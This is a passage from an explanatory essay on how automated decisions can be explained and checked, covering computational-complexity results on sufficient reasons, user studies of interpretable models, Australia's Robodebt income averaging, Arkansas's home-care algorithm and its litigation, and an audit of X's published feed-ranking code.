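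Reordering the tests doesn't solve the problem. If the tree tests debt first, this applicant gets the short reason she should have. But someone with low debt, a low income and late payments now goes through all three tests, and his low debt appears among the reasons for refusing him, even though he would have been refused with any level of debt. If the tree tests late payments first, payment history appears on the path of everyone with high debt. So every tree for this policy puts an irrelevant fact on somebody's path.

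The applicant needs what Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call a *sufficient reason*: a set of facts about a person that guarantees the result, whatever her other facts are. "High debt and low income" is a sufficient reason for her refusal, but so is "high debt" alone, which tells her more.

The CORELS list has the same weakness. The first rule applies to a man of 19 with five prior offences, so the later rules aren't checked and the reason he sees is his age and sex. But his five offences alone would have produced the same prediction for a man or woman of any age.

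### Finding the smallest reason

With three yes-or-no facts, anyone can find the smallest sufficient reason by trying all eight combinations, but 30 facts have more than a billion. Barceló and colleagues therefore compared how quickly the work grows with model size for three types of model. They treated one type as more interpretable than another if a computer could answer questions about its results more easily.

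The smallest reason for a refusal is easy to find in a linear model. For example, the lender's policy can also be written as a points table, with 2 points for high debt, 1 for a low income and 1 for late payments, and a refusal at 2 points or more. We add the applicant's points from largest to smallest and stop when they reach 2. For the applicant with high debt, that fact alone is enough. This works because each fact adds the same number of points regardless of the others. In a tree, the effect of one fact can depend on several others, so a program may have to search through combinations of facts.

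The problem is NP-complete for both ordinary trees and decision diagrams, which are like trees except that separate branches can rejoin. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. For neural networks, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is harder still under standard assumptions. Even confirming that a proposed reason is sufficient becomes difficult, because the program has to establish that no combination of the remaining facts would change the result.

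The ranking depends on the question. In this table, "fast" means that the work grows in polynomial time, and nobody knows a fast general method for any of the other entries:

| Question | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this reason sufficient? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
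| What is the smallest change that reverses the result? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| How many people who share these facts would get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Answering the last question requires counting every possible combination of the remaining facts. This is as hard for linear models as for neural networks, although a program can efficiently approximate the answer for linear models. Between trees and linear models, neither is easier on every question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this approach from single decisions to whole models.

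The results describe the worst cases, so people can still explain a tree with ten branches. A program can also quickly shorten the reason for a tree's result. It starts with all the facts on the path and tries dropping each in turn, leaving a fact out if the rest still guarantee the result. For the applicant with high debt, it would drop her income and keep her debt. But this method doesn't always find the smallest reason. If it starts with "aged 18–20 and male" for the man with five prior offences, it can't drop either fact, so it never finds the single fact that would have been enough.

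Barceló and colleagues say their measure isn't the definitive notion of interpretability, since most definitions depend on people. A computer might take a thousandth of a second to find a reason that no applicant could understand.

### Readers who saw the model and missed its mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people gain from seeing how a simple model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw how much each fact added to the price, and others saw only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception, so any difference in behaviour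 came from how they presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Before seeing each of the model's predictions, they guessed what it would be. Those who saw the inside of the two-fact model guessed best, as the researchers had expected. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Following the predictions would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

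The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the model's prediction less than people who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the model's workings made larger errors on its price than people who could not, and people who had no model came closest to the actual price.

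A second experiment divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and produced much the same results. The researchers suspected that the visible numbers had distracted participants from the unusual apartments. Two further experiments support this explanation. When people first estimated every price themselves, those who then saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings nearly disappeared.

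These participants were members of the public doing a short paid task, and judges may behave differently. Still, the experiments cast doubt on one benefit people expect from readable models. A judge reading the CORELS list might not notice that it omits the seriousness of the offence. The third experiment suggests that she should assess the defendant herself before looking at the prediction.

### Why does age predict rearrest?

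Researchers can make even a fairly detailed model of recidivism readable. In *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the Broward data that scores each fact about a defendant separately and adds up the scores, then converted it into a short function in C++, a common programming language. A defendant's age contributes 3.13 at 18, 0.59 at 21 and −0.72 at 46. Being 21 rather than 18 therefore lowers the total by 2.54, almost as much as the 2.99 difference between 38 prior offences and none. An official who objected to part of the function could edit it, for example by limiting how much prior offences can add.

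The function doesn't show why being 18 to 20 has so much weight. People that age may commit more crimes, be stopped by police more often, or be worse at avoiding arrest. The reason matters because the model predicts arrests. If heavy policing produces many of them, a court that detains people with high scores will be responding partly to what the police did. Lipton raises a related concern that crime-forecasting models can perpetuate a cycle of over-policing and imprisonment in the same neighbourhoods.

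Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls this kind of gap "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to explain. Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he originally ran with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and eventually the board becomes segregated. The model is easy to understand, but it shows only how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences. To explain a real city, researchers needed evidence that such preferences influence where people move, and they did not test this until many years later.

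Sullivan contrasts this with a neural network that recognises skin cancer from photographs. No one can follow its calculation, but doctors already know a good deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a mole needs a biopsy. She concludes that link uncertainty limits what people can learn about the world from a model more than the model's opacity does.

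Her examples come from housing and medicine, but the distinction fits recidivism well. A defendant can understand every line of the CORELS list without learning why young men are more likely to be rearrested. Rudin agrees that the factors these models use need not be causes. Researchers would have to look outside the model to find the reasons, for example by comparing arrests with surveys in which people report their own offences.

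Readability still helps, because researchers can test the link between a factor and an outcome only if they know the model relies on that factor. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Before anyone noticed this, doctors might have assumed that the network's answers had a medical basis. If the model had been a rule list, they could have seen from the start that it used the word.

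### Explaining the decision but hiding the model

Publishing a model would let defendants and applicants read it, but competitors could also copy it. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) propose a compromise in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. A lender would use a readable set of rules, keep it private, and give each refused applicant a true reason for the refusal. But each reason reveals part of the model. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was under $5,000, a competitor learns that the lender refuses everyone with an income that low.

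Their method therefore adds facts that narrow the reason. The lender might say "income under $5,000 and aged 20 or under", which is true of the applicant and always leads to a refusal, but hides that older people with the same income would also be refused. A program chooses the added facts so that the reason covers as few other refused applicants as possible.

The researchers tested the method on three sets of credit records, with simulated attackers who could submit up to 2,000 applications. On two of the three, the model was generally harder for them to copy than when the lender disclosed its actual rules. The reasons were also always faithful, meaning that the model refused everyone who matched one. The researchers compared these reasons with explanations from LIME, a popular post-hoc method that approximates a model around one case. On FICO's data, LIME's explanations also matched 19.8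 per cent of the applicants the model would have approved.

This definition of faithfulness allows the same defect that the toy tree had by accident. "Income under $5,000 and aged 20 or under" is a sufficient reason, but the applicant's age had nothing to do with her refusal. She might wait until she is 21, apply again and be refused again. Under the researchers' proposal, the lender would warn her that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but she still wouldn't know that one of the stated facts was irrelevant.

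Under this arrangement, someone in Loomis's position would at least learn a combination of his answers that always leads to a high score. But he would have to trust the company that the combination always has this result, because checking would require access to the model or to many other defendants' results.

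## Robodebt and Arkansas home care, two sets of hand-written rules

Eric Loomis could not find out how a private company turned his answers into a score. People who rely on public benefits have had similar trouble with hand-written rules, even very simple ones. Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, depended on dividing one number by 26. Arkansas used a flowchart of about 20 printed pages to decide how many hours of help disabled people would get at home. Thousands of people in both places received results they could not explain, and many were wrong.

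### One division and a false debt

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office mostly has totals for the year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, the federal Department of Human Services devised the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which in its basic form takes two lines:

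```
averaged income = income for the year / 26
debt = benefit paid − benefit due on the averaged income
```

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings for those fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

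Under an invented and simplified tariff, her benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. She was entitled to the full A$500 each time and received A$6,500 in total. On the averaged income, she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, or A$650 in total. The department therefore claims A$5,850 from someone who owes nothing. The yearly total and the division are both correct, but the method wrongly assumes that she earned the same amount all year.

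Averaging can also miss a real debt. If a man claims the same benefit all year and earns A$200 every second fortnight without reporting it, he is overpaid by A$50 in each of those 13 fortnights. But his earnings average A$100 a fortnight, which is not enough to reduce the benefit, so the calculation finds no overpayment.

Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he explains that stable earnings are unlikely for the many recipients who don't work standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford had worked out the averaging rule and warned about it in 2017, but it was so crude that he found it hard to believe. He told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken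 Robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

### What recipients had to prove

Early in the scheme, the department wrote to people whose income in the tax records did not match what they had reported. It asked them to confirm or correct the figure online, and warned that it would otherwise use the tax office's information, which might result in a debt. The letters did not explain the division by 26. The woman in the example might have confirmed A$26,000 as her correct income for the year without realising that this could produce a false debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in 2017 that the early letters were unclear and left out the phone number of the team handling the reviews.

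Before the scheme, department staff usually investigated a mismatch by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to show what she had earned each fortnight, using payslips or bank statements that could be six years old. If she couldn't, the department used the average.

If the letter had included one sentence saying that the department had spread her yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, she could have seen what had gone wrong. She would still have needed the old records to prove it. Robodebt failed people in two separate ways, by not disclosing the rule and by making them provide the evidence.

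Some recipients challenged their debts successfully. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme was running. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and each applied only to the person who had appealed. The department accepted these losses and kept averaging other people's incomes.

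In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that a debt the department had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid. The department had nothing that could show the debt existed, because a person's average income over a year does not establish what they earned in a particular fortnight. That month the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, almost three years after the scheme had come under what APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) calls heavy public criticism.

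### The Royal Commission and the compensation

Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered her report in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Her inquiry had heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In the preface to the report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable".

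Opacity explains why recipients found the debts hard to contest, but not why the scheme began or lasted. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would not comply with social security law, and officials who understood the rule well enough to doubt it let the scheme go ahead.

The report's 57 recommendations include a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. The commission also wanted agencies to explain these decisions in plain language on their websites and to make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The explanations are for recipients, who need to know what the department did with their income, and access to the rules and algorithms would let experts check whether the software follows the law.

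Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government had collected about A$751 million of this before it began giving refunds and cancelling the remaining debts. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement under which the government would pay A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, and would not pursue the invalid debts, according to Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) values the first settlement at more than A$1.8 billion, roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the interest.

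The people leading the class action later appealed. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) records that further evidence had persuaded them that the first settlement was not fair and reasonable, and that they wanted to bring new claims. The government agreed to pay more, and the Federal Court approved the new terms on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives these amounts:

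| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation | A$475 million |
| Legal costs | A$13.5 million |
| Running the settlement | Up to A$60 million |

Recipients who registered could choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment. The law firm running the settlement expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, so someone who received a debt letter in 2016 and chose an assessment will have waited about twelve years.

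### From 280 questions to a number of hours

Robodebt's rule could be written in a few sentences, but the Arkansas rules were so long that publishing them would have done little to help most of the people they affected.

ARChoices is a programme under Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes. It pays for help with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating, so that people who might otherwise need a nursing home can stay at home. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each applicant and used her own judgement to set the weekly hours of help. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services, a state agency unconnected with its Australian namesake, began setting the hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. InterRAI, an international coalition of health researchers, designed the algorithm, drawing on studies of care and writing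 the rules by hand.

Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout by the lawyers who challenged the system, and Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, describe how it worked:

1. A nurse asked more than 280 questions and entered the answers in a computer. For many everyday tasks, the answer was a score from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent).
2. The software used about 60 of the answers. They included diagnoses, treatments, symptoms such as fever and weight loss, and the help a person needed to eat, use the toilet and move in bed.
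3. A flowchart sorted the person into one of 23 groups.
4. Each group had a fixed number of weekly hours, which the nurse could not change.

Lecher reports that for some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on any of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. A 3 means "limited" assistance and a 4 means "extensive" assistance, and two nurses could easily disagree about which word described the same person.

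Kevin De Liban, the lead lawyer at Legal Aid, also argued that falling ill could reduce someone's hours. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithm, denied this and said that it allowed for such cases. A small set of invented rules shows how the effect could arise:

```
if help score ≥ 12 and feeding tube:   46 hours
else if pneumonia:                     25 hours
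else if help score ≥ 12:               32 hours
else:                                  15 hours
```

A woman with a help score of 12 and neither condition gets 32 hours. If she catches pneumonia, the second rule applies before the third is reached, and she gets 25. If she recovers but a nurse scores her at 11, she gets 15. Each line is easy to read, but its effect depends on the lines above it.

A person's hours depend on how the groups are applied as well as how they are defined. VHCA's *Calculation Guide 48 RUG IV* (2024), which covers a related system for nursing homes, describes two methods. In one, staff assign the first group in a ranked list whose conditions a person meets. In the other, they find every group she qualifies for and take account of how much care each group typically requires. If the invented rules gave her the highest number of hours she qualified for, pneumonia could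 not lower her hours.

### "It's not me; it's the computer"

According to Legal Aid's handout, the state reviewed the new system in May 2016 and found that 47 per cent of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Arkansas officials pointed out that many others had gained. The state produced no figures on the size of the gains and losses, so outsiders could not tell whether it was providing less care overall or distributing it differently.

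Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been receiving 56 hours of home care a week. After a visit in 2016 that seemed no different from earlier ones, the nurse told her she would get 32. Her condition had not improved. Seven recipients who later sued the state had lost an average of 43 per cent of their care. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) reports that they had gone without meals, sat in their own waste and risked falls.

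The nurses could tell people which answers they had entered and how many hours the computer had returned, but not how one led to the other. De Liban recalled that they usually replied, "It's not me; it's the computer." The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm either and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

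Recipients also received an 18-page report of their assessment with the notice of their hours. They could check it for wrong answers, but most answers had no effect on the hours, and the report did not show which ones did. Accurate answers could also mislead, as when a nurse recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

Appeals rarely succeeded. Lecher reports that of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, mostly Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments. The other 187 results may still have been wrong, because neither the recipients nor the officials hearing the appeals could easily have found an error in the software.

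### The errors found in court

Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016. One of its clients was Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with advanced dementia who was confined to bed and used a feeding tube. The algorithm had cut her weekly care from 46 hours to 35. At the trial in October, De Liban asked Fries whether he could work out a person's group by hand from her assessment, and Fries did so for Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state agreed to restore her hours.

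The state's software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. In a later report to the state, Fries estimated that the omission had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of recipients. He would not call it an error, because New York used the same version and he considered the more common version only slightly better for Arkansas. The supplier did admit to coding cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours.

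In internal emails, officials discussed whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the mistake. To appeal over it, recipients would have had to find a coding error that the department had missed. One official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

Fries needed only the written rules and Jacobs's answers to find that Jacobs's result was wrong. The state might have caught both problems if it had given the same material to an independent expert before introducing the system, or worked through a sample of cases by hand.

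### What the courts required

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. Price Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found that the state had not given Jacobs adequate notice, but he dismissed her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards, meaning ones people could find out. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016), the state could not reduce her hours until it explained the specific reasons in writing. Jacobs died eleven days after the ruling. Earlier in the case, Marshall had declined to ban the assessment tool, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), so in effect the state could keep its complicated rule as long as it explained the results.

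A court dealing with a similar programme in Idaho had reached much the same view. The U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) states that Idaho's notices did not explain why people's care budgets had fallen, so they could not challenge the reductions effectively.

In the second Arkansas case, seven recipients argued in a state court in January 2017 that the department had introduced the algorithm without properly announcing it to the public. Judge Wendell Griffen agreed in May 2018. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, he found that the official notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change. He barred the state from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly.

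That ruling caused problems for other people who needed care. *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reported a backlog of 870 applications, with another 1,360 people due for their yearly assessment. The state then put the rule through the required procedure. Disabled recipients told legislators that the algorithm had left them with too little help, and two committees recommended rejecting the rule, but it passed, according to the same newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The judge had lifted his ban by the time the state's appeal was decided, as the Supreme Court of Arkansas notes in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

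The federal ruling led the state to improve its notices by listing which answers had changed since a person's previous assessment. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling, but the state cut them again once it had revised its notices. The state later adopted a different assessment tool, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* reports a new complaint that the state's notices did not explain reductions either. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three recipients and promised further changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care cuts* (2023).

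### Does a benefit rule have to be simple?

Richard Eppink, a lawyer who fought the Idaho case, told Lecher that a system too complex to explain to the people it affects is not doing its job. Fries found this argument strange. He accepted that most people could not easily understand his algorithm, but did not think this was a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said. He thought a detailed system could match care to people's needs more closely, and that the public would have to trust the experts who designed it.

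Fries has a point about the alternative, since a nurse's judgement can be opaque too. Two nurses might give the same person different hours of care without writing down a rule that anyone could check. Arkansas had justified the algorithm partly as protection against favouritism, although recipients said the state had no evidence of any.

The comparison with a washing machine is less convincing. The machine's owner can see whether the clothes are clean without knowing how it works. Jacobs's family could see that 35 hours were too few, but could not tell whether the software had failed to follow its rules, the rules were unsuitable for her, or the state had decided to spend less. The family would have needed a different challenge for each.

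### Five causes of opacity, and their remedies

Recipients in both places asked why they had got a particular result. They went without an answer for several reasons, and removing one of them often left the others in place:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agency does not disclose the rule | Robodebt's early letters did not mention the division by 26 | State the rule in the letter |
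| Nobody connects the rule to the person's own data | Arkansas recipients had 18 pages of answers but did not know which ones counted | List the answers that decided the result |
| Many branches interact | One answer could move a person to a group with very different hours | Trace her path and test nearby answers, or simplify the rules |
| Staff cannot explain the result | Nurses could report only what the computer returned | Train staff and give them a readable record of each calculation |
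| The software does not follow the rule | The supplier coded cerebral palsy incorrectly | Recalculate a sample of cases independently |

The last row does not apply to Robodebt's averaging. The software divided by 26 because its designers wanted it to, so testing the code against their instructions would have found nothing wrong. Finding the fault required comparing those instructions with the law.

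### Disclosure of rules and of learned models

Legal Aid used what it had learned in the Arkansas litigation to write a handout for recipients. It lists diagnoses, treatments and daily tasks that affect their hours of care, explains the scale from 0 to 6, and advises them to check whether the nurse has recorded them as more capable than they are. The advice fits in a few pages because each answer the algorithm uses has a meaning that people already know.

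Disclosing the loan applicant's network would achieve less. If the lender published all 50,000 parameters, an expert could run the applicant's data through the network and check that the lender had reported the output correctly. But the expert could not point to a branch that refused her, the way Fries could point to a group for Jacobs.

An omission would also be harder to recognise in a neural network. Anyone comparing the two versions of the Arkansas algorithm could see that one did not use diabetes. If a network learned to give diabetes almost no weight, there would be no written rule to show that this was a mistake. Researchers could change the diabetes entry for many people and measure the effect, but they would still have to decide how large the effect should be.

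A lawyer could find the conflict between Robodebt's rule and Australian social security law by comparing the two. The law was concerned with income in each fortnight, but the rule used a yearly average instead. Finding a similar conflict in a neural network usually means testing its outputs, because no line of the code states the policy the network has learned.

Disclosing a hand-written rule can still leave its numbers unexplained. The Arkansas algorithm determined which groups needed more care than others, but the state chose how many hours each group received. Legal Aid reports that the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those choices. An expert could therefore trace how a recipient was assigned to a group and still find nobody who could justify the group's hours. Officials could at least choose a new number, give their reasons, and know which group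 it would affect. An engineer who changed one of the network's 50,000 parameters would have to test the network to find out whose loans the change affected.

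## X's published feed code and what it leaves unexplained

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses hand-written rules and learned models to choose posts for its "For You" feed, and it has published much of the code for both. The feed shows users posts from accounts they follow and from accounts they don't follow. When the company released the first code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Several larger releases have followed, so the feed is a good test of how well published code explains results, such as why one post appeared in a user's feed or why another reached few people.

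### Multiplying predictions by weights

In every version, the software first gathers candidate posts. A learned model then estimates the probability that this particular user will take various actions on each post, such as liking it or reporting it. The software combines these estimates into a score:

```
score = sum of (scoring weight × probability of the action)
```

People at X choose the scoring weights, which are separate from the learned model's parameters.

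Suppose the feed has to order two posts for one user. Post A is a holiday photo from an account she follows, and post B is a stranger's complaint about parking. The probabilities in the table are invented, but the scoring weights are from 2023. The weights for likes and replies come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* by ernests, and the weight for reports comes from the newsletter helloai.

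| Action | Scoring weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 | 0.04% | −0.148 |
| Score | | | 0.198 | | 0.277 |

B comes first, although the user is five times as likely to like A, because B's higher chance of a reply outweighs everything else. The arithmetic fully accounts for the order, but it doesn't explain why the model put B's chance of a reply at 3 per cent. That depends on the model's parameters and on what the user has done before.

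### What the 2023 code left out

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed the first release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter had published the code for training its ranking models but withheld the trained models and the data, because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. Twitter suggested training the models on simulated data instead. Doing so might teach an engineer how to build a recommender system, but it would not reveal why Twitter had shown a particular post to a particular user. Narayanan considers this an inherent limitation of publishing any social media platform's code. He adds that models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

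The scoring weights weren't in the code either. Staff adjusted them often and stored them separately, so Twitter had to publish them in another file. It had already changed that file once by the time Narayanan wrote. He thought the formula that uses these weights was the most important thing the company had revealed, and Twitter could have published it without releasing any code.

The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. Narayanan warned that this doesn't mean those posts reach two to four times as many people. In the example, doubling A's score would move it ahead of B, but doubling B's score would change nothing, because B is already first. The effect on a post's audience also depends on how people respond once they see it. Only Twitter could know the size of the effect, and only if it had measured it in an experiment.

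### An audit that started from the feed

X updated this code substantially in September 2025. The new version used Grok, a language model from Musk's company xAI, to label posts for moderation and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, audited this version. Audits of source code are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms on online platforms, only one of which had inspected source code directly, and that study did not concern a recommender system.

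The repository contains about 615,000 lines, so the researchers didn't read it from beginning to end. They first listed the parts that X had publicly described as active or new. Then they started from the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each part's inputs backward. They set aside code that the feed no longer used. For the rest, they continued until they found the source of each input or could trace it no further within the repository. They use the term "dead end" for a place where code in use depends on something X has not released.

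They also sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula for an account's reputation score |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values used in production | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from strangers, 0.75 unless X has changed it |
| III, interface only | A call to an outside component and the kind of result it returns | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
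| IV, opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

Anyone with a calculator can work through the reputation formula, a class I component. It takes a small number derived from who follows the account and computes 130 + 5.21 × ln(number), rounded and kept between 0 and 100. An account whose number is 0.0001 gets 130 − 47.99, or 82, before any penalty for following far more people than follow it. But both the number and the score's effect on ranking depend on data that X has not released.

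To show how the classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer trace how the software evaluates a paying subscriber's reply for someone who doesn't follow the author. An auditor can verify that the reply must be less than 48 hours old and not a duplicate (class I). About 35 sources can supply posts by strangers, but settings outside the code determine which ones run (class II). The author's subscription status and any Grok labels come from outside services (class III). Another outside service, a model called Navi, returns 15 probabilities, which the software multiplies by weights that are not in the release. If X uses the default settings, two factors of 0.75, one for posts from strangers and one for replies, then reduce the score to 56.25 per cent of its value.

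The auditor could therefore explain why the software rejected a three-day-old reply. For a two-hour-old reply, she could describe the steps that produced its score but not calculate the score.

### Thirteen dead ends

The audit found 13 dead ends, six in class III, four in class IV and three in class II:

| Subject | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Models and scores | The Navi ranking model; an alternative ranking model called Phoenix; the services that compare a user's interests with a post; the data and settings behind reputation scores |
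| Grok's labels | The model and prompts that produce them; the definitions of the labels; the identities of the topic categories |
| Lists and products | The process that selects evergreen posts; the contents of the evergreen video index; the source of verification marks other than the paid one; the product behind the feed's video carousel |
| Settings | The values of 30 ranking weights; the switches that turn Grok labels, Phoenix and other parts on or off |

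All 30 ranking weights default to 0 in the published code. With those defaults, the formula would give every post a score of zero, so all posts would tie.

Grok labels some posts as spam and gives posts a score for "slop", but the code doesn't define either term. It receives the spam label from Grok and removes the post if X has switched on the relevant filter. Someone whose post was wrongly labelled could learn from the code that the filter exists, but not why Grok labelled the post as spam. The Arkansas recipients were in a better position because they could at least argue about a scale that used words such as "limited" and "extensive".

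Grok can label a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and doesn't influence recommendations, and the researchers found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the software can count how many posts of each kind it served and log the totals with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X has turned it on or who uses the logs.

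The first 2023 release of X's feed code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for readers who followed the author and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version has no such multipliers, but its ranking model takes the author's subscription status as an input. That input may raise scores, lower them or hardly matter. To find out, a researcher would have to run the model on matched pairs of posts that differ only in the author's status, but X has not published the model.

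The audit describes only the released code, so the researchers could not tell which settings X uses in the live feed or how often any mechanism operates there. They used Claude to help search the code, then checked every claim about the code themselves against one archived version.

### Old code that looks like secrecy

Leftover code can also mislead an auditor. The 2025 update rebuilt the feed around a new central program but left three of the 2023 programs, with their components, in the repository. These files refer to 36 settings that the current version doesn't define anywhere, and an auditor can mistake each one for a value that X has withheld.

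Bekavac and Mayer found all 36 in the code from July 2023, with their names and default values. The 36 include the 17 scoring weights of the old ranking model and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. The released feed never runs these filters, but someone who found them and didn't check this might have accused X of secretly suppressing its competitors' posts. The researchers acknowledge that they would have made such mistakes themselves without checking.

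### The 2026 repository

In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten system. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it, because their work had already begun and X's help pages still referred to the older code. In the new system's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), xAI claims, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system."

A hand-engineered feature is an input that people have designed, such as the reputation score. The rewritten system instead gives its ranking model, Phoenix, a record of what the user has liked, replied to, shared and so on. Phoenix, whose code xAI adapted from an earlier version of Grok, is a transformer like microgpt. During training, Phoenix learns which parts of a user's history help predict what she will do next.

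Although X claims to have removed most heuristics, many remain. According to the same documentation, filters remove posts that are too old, come from blocked accounts or contain words the user has muted. After scoring, one rule lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Final filters remove deleted posts, spam and violence. People wrote all of these rules, and a reader can follow them in the code.

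In May, X added a small pre-trained version of Phoenix, with two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers (microgpt has one layer and embeddings of 16). Outsiders could then run the whole process, from finding posts to ranking them, without training a model first. This was an advance on 2023, when Narayanan thought privacy would generally prevent platforms from releasing such models. But the small model is not the one that ranks the live feed. If a researcher found that it favoured short posts, she would still have to show that the production model did the same. Even small differences in design can lead a model to learn a different method, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues found with networks trained to add.

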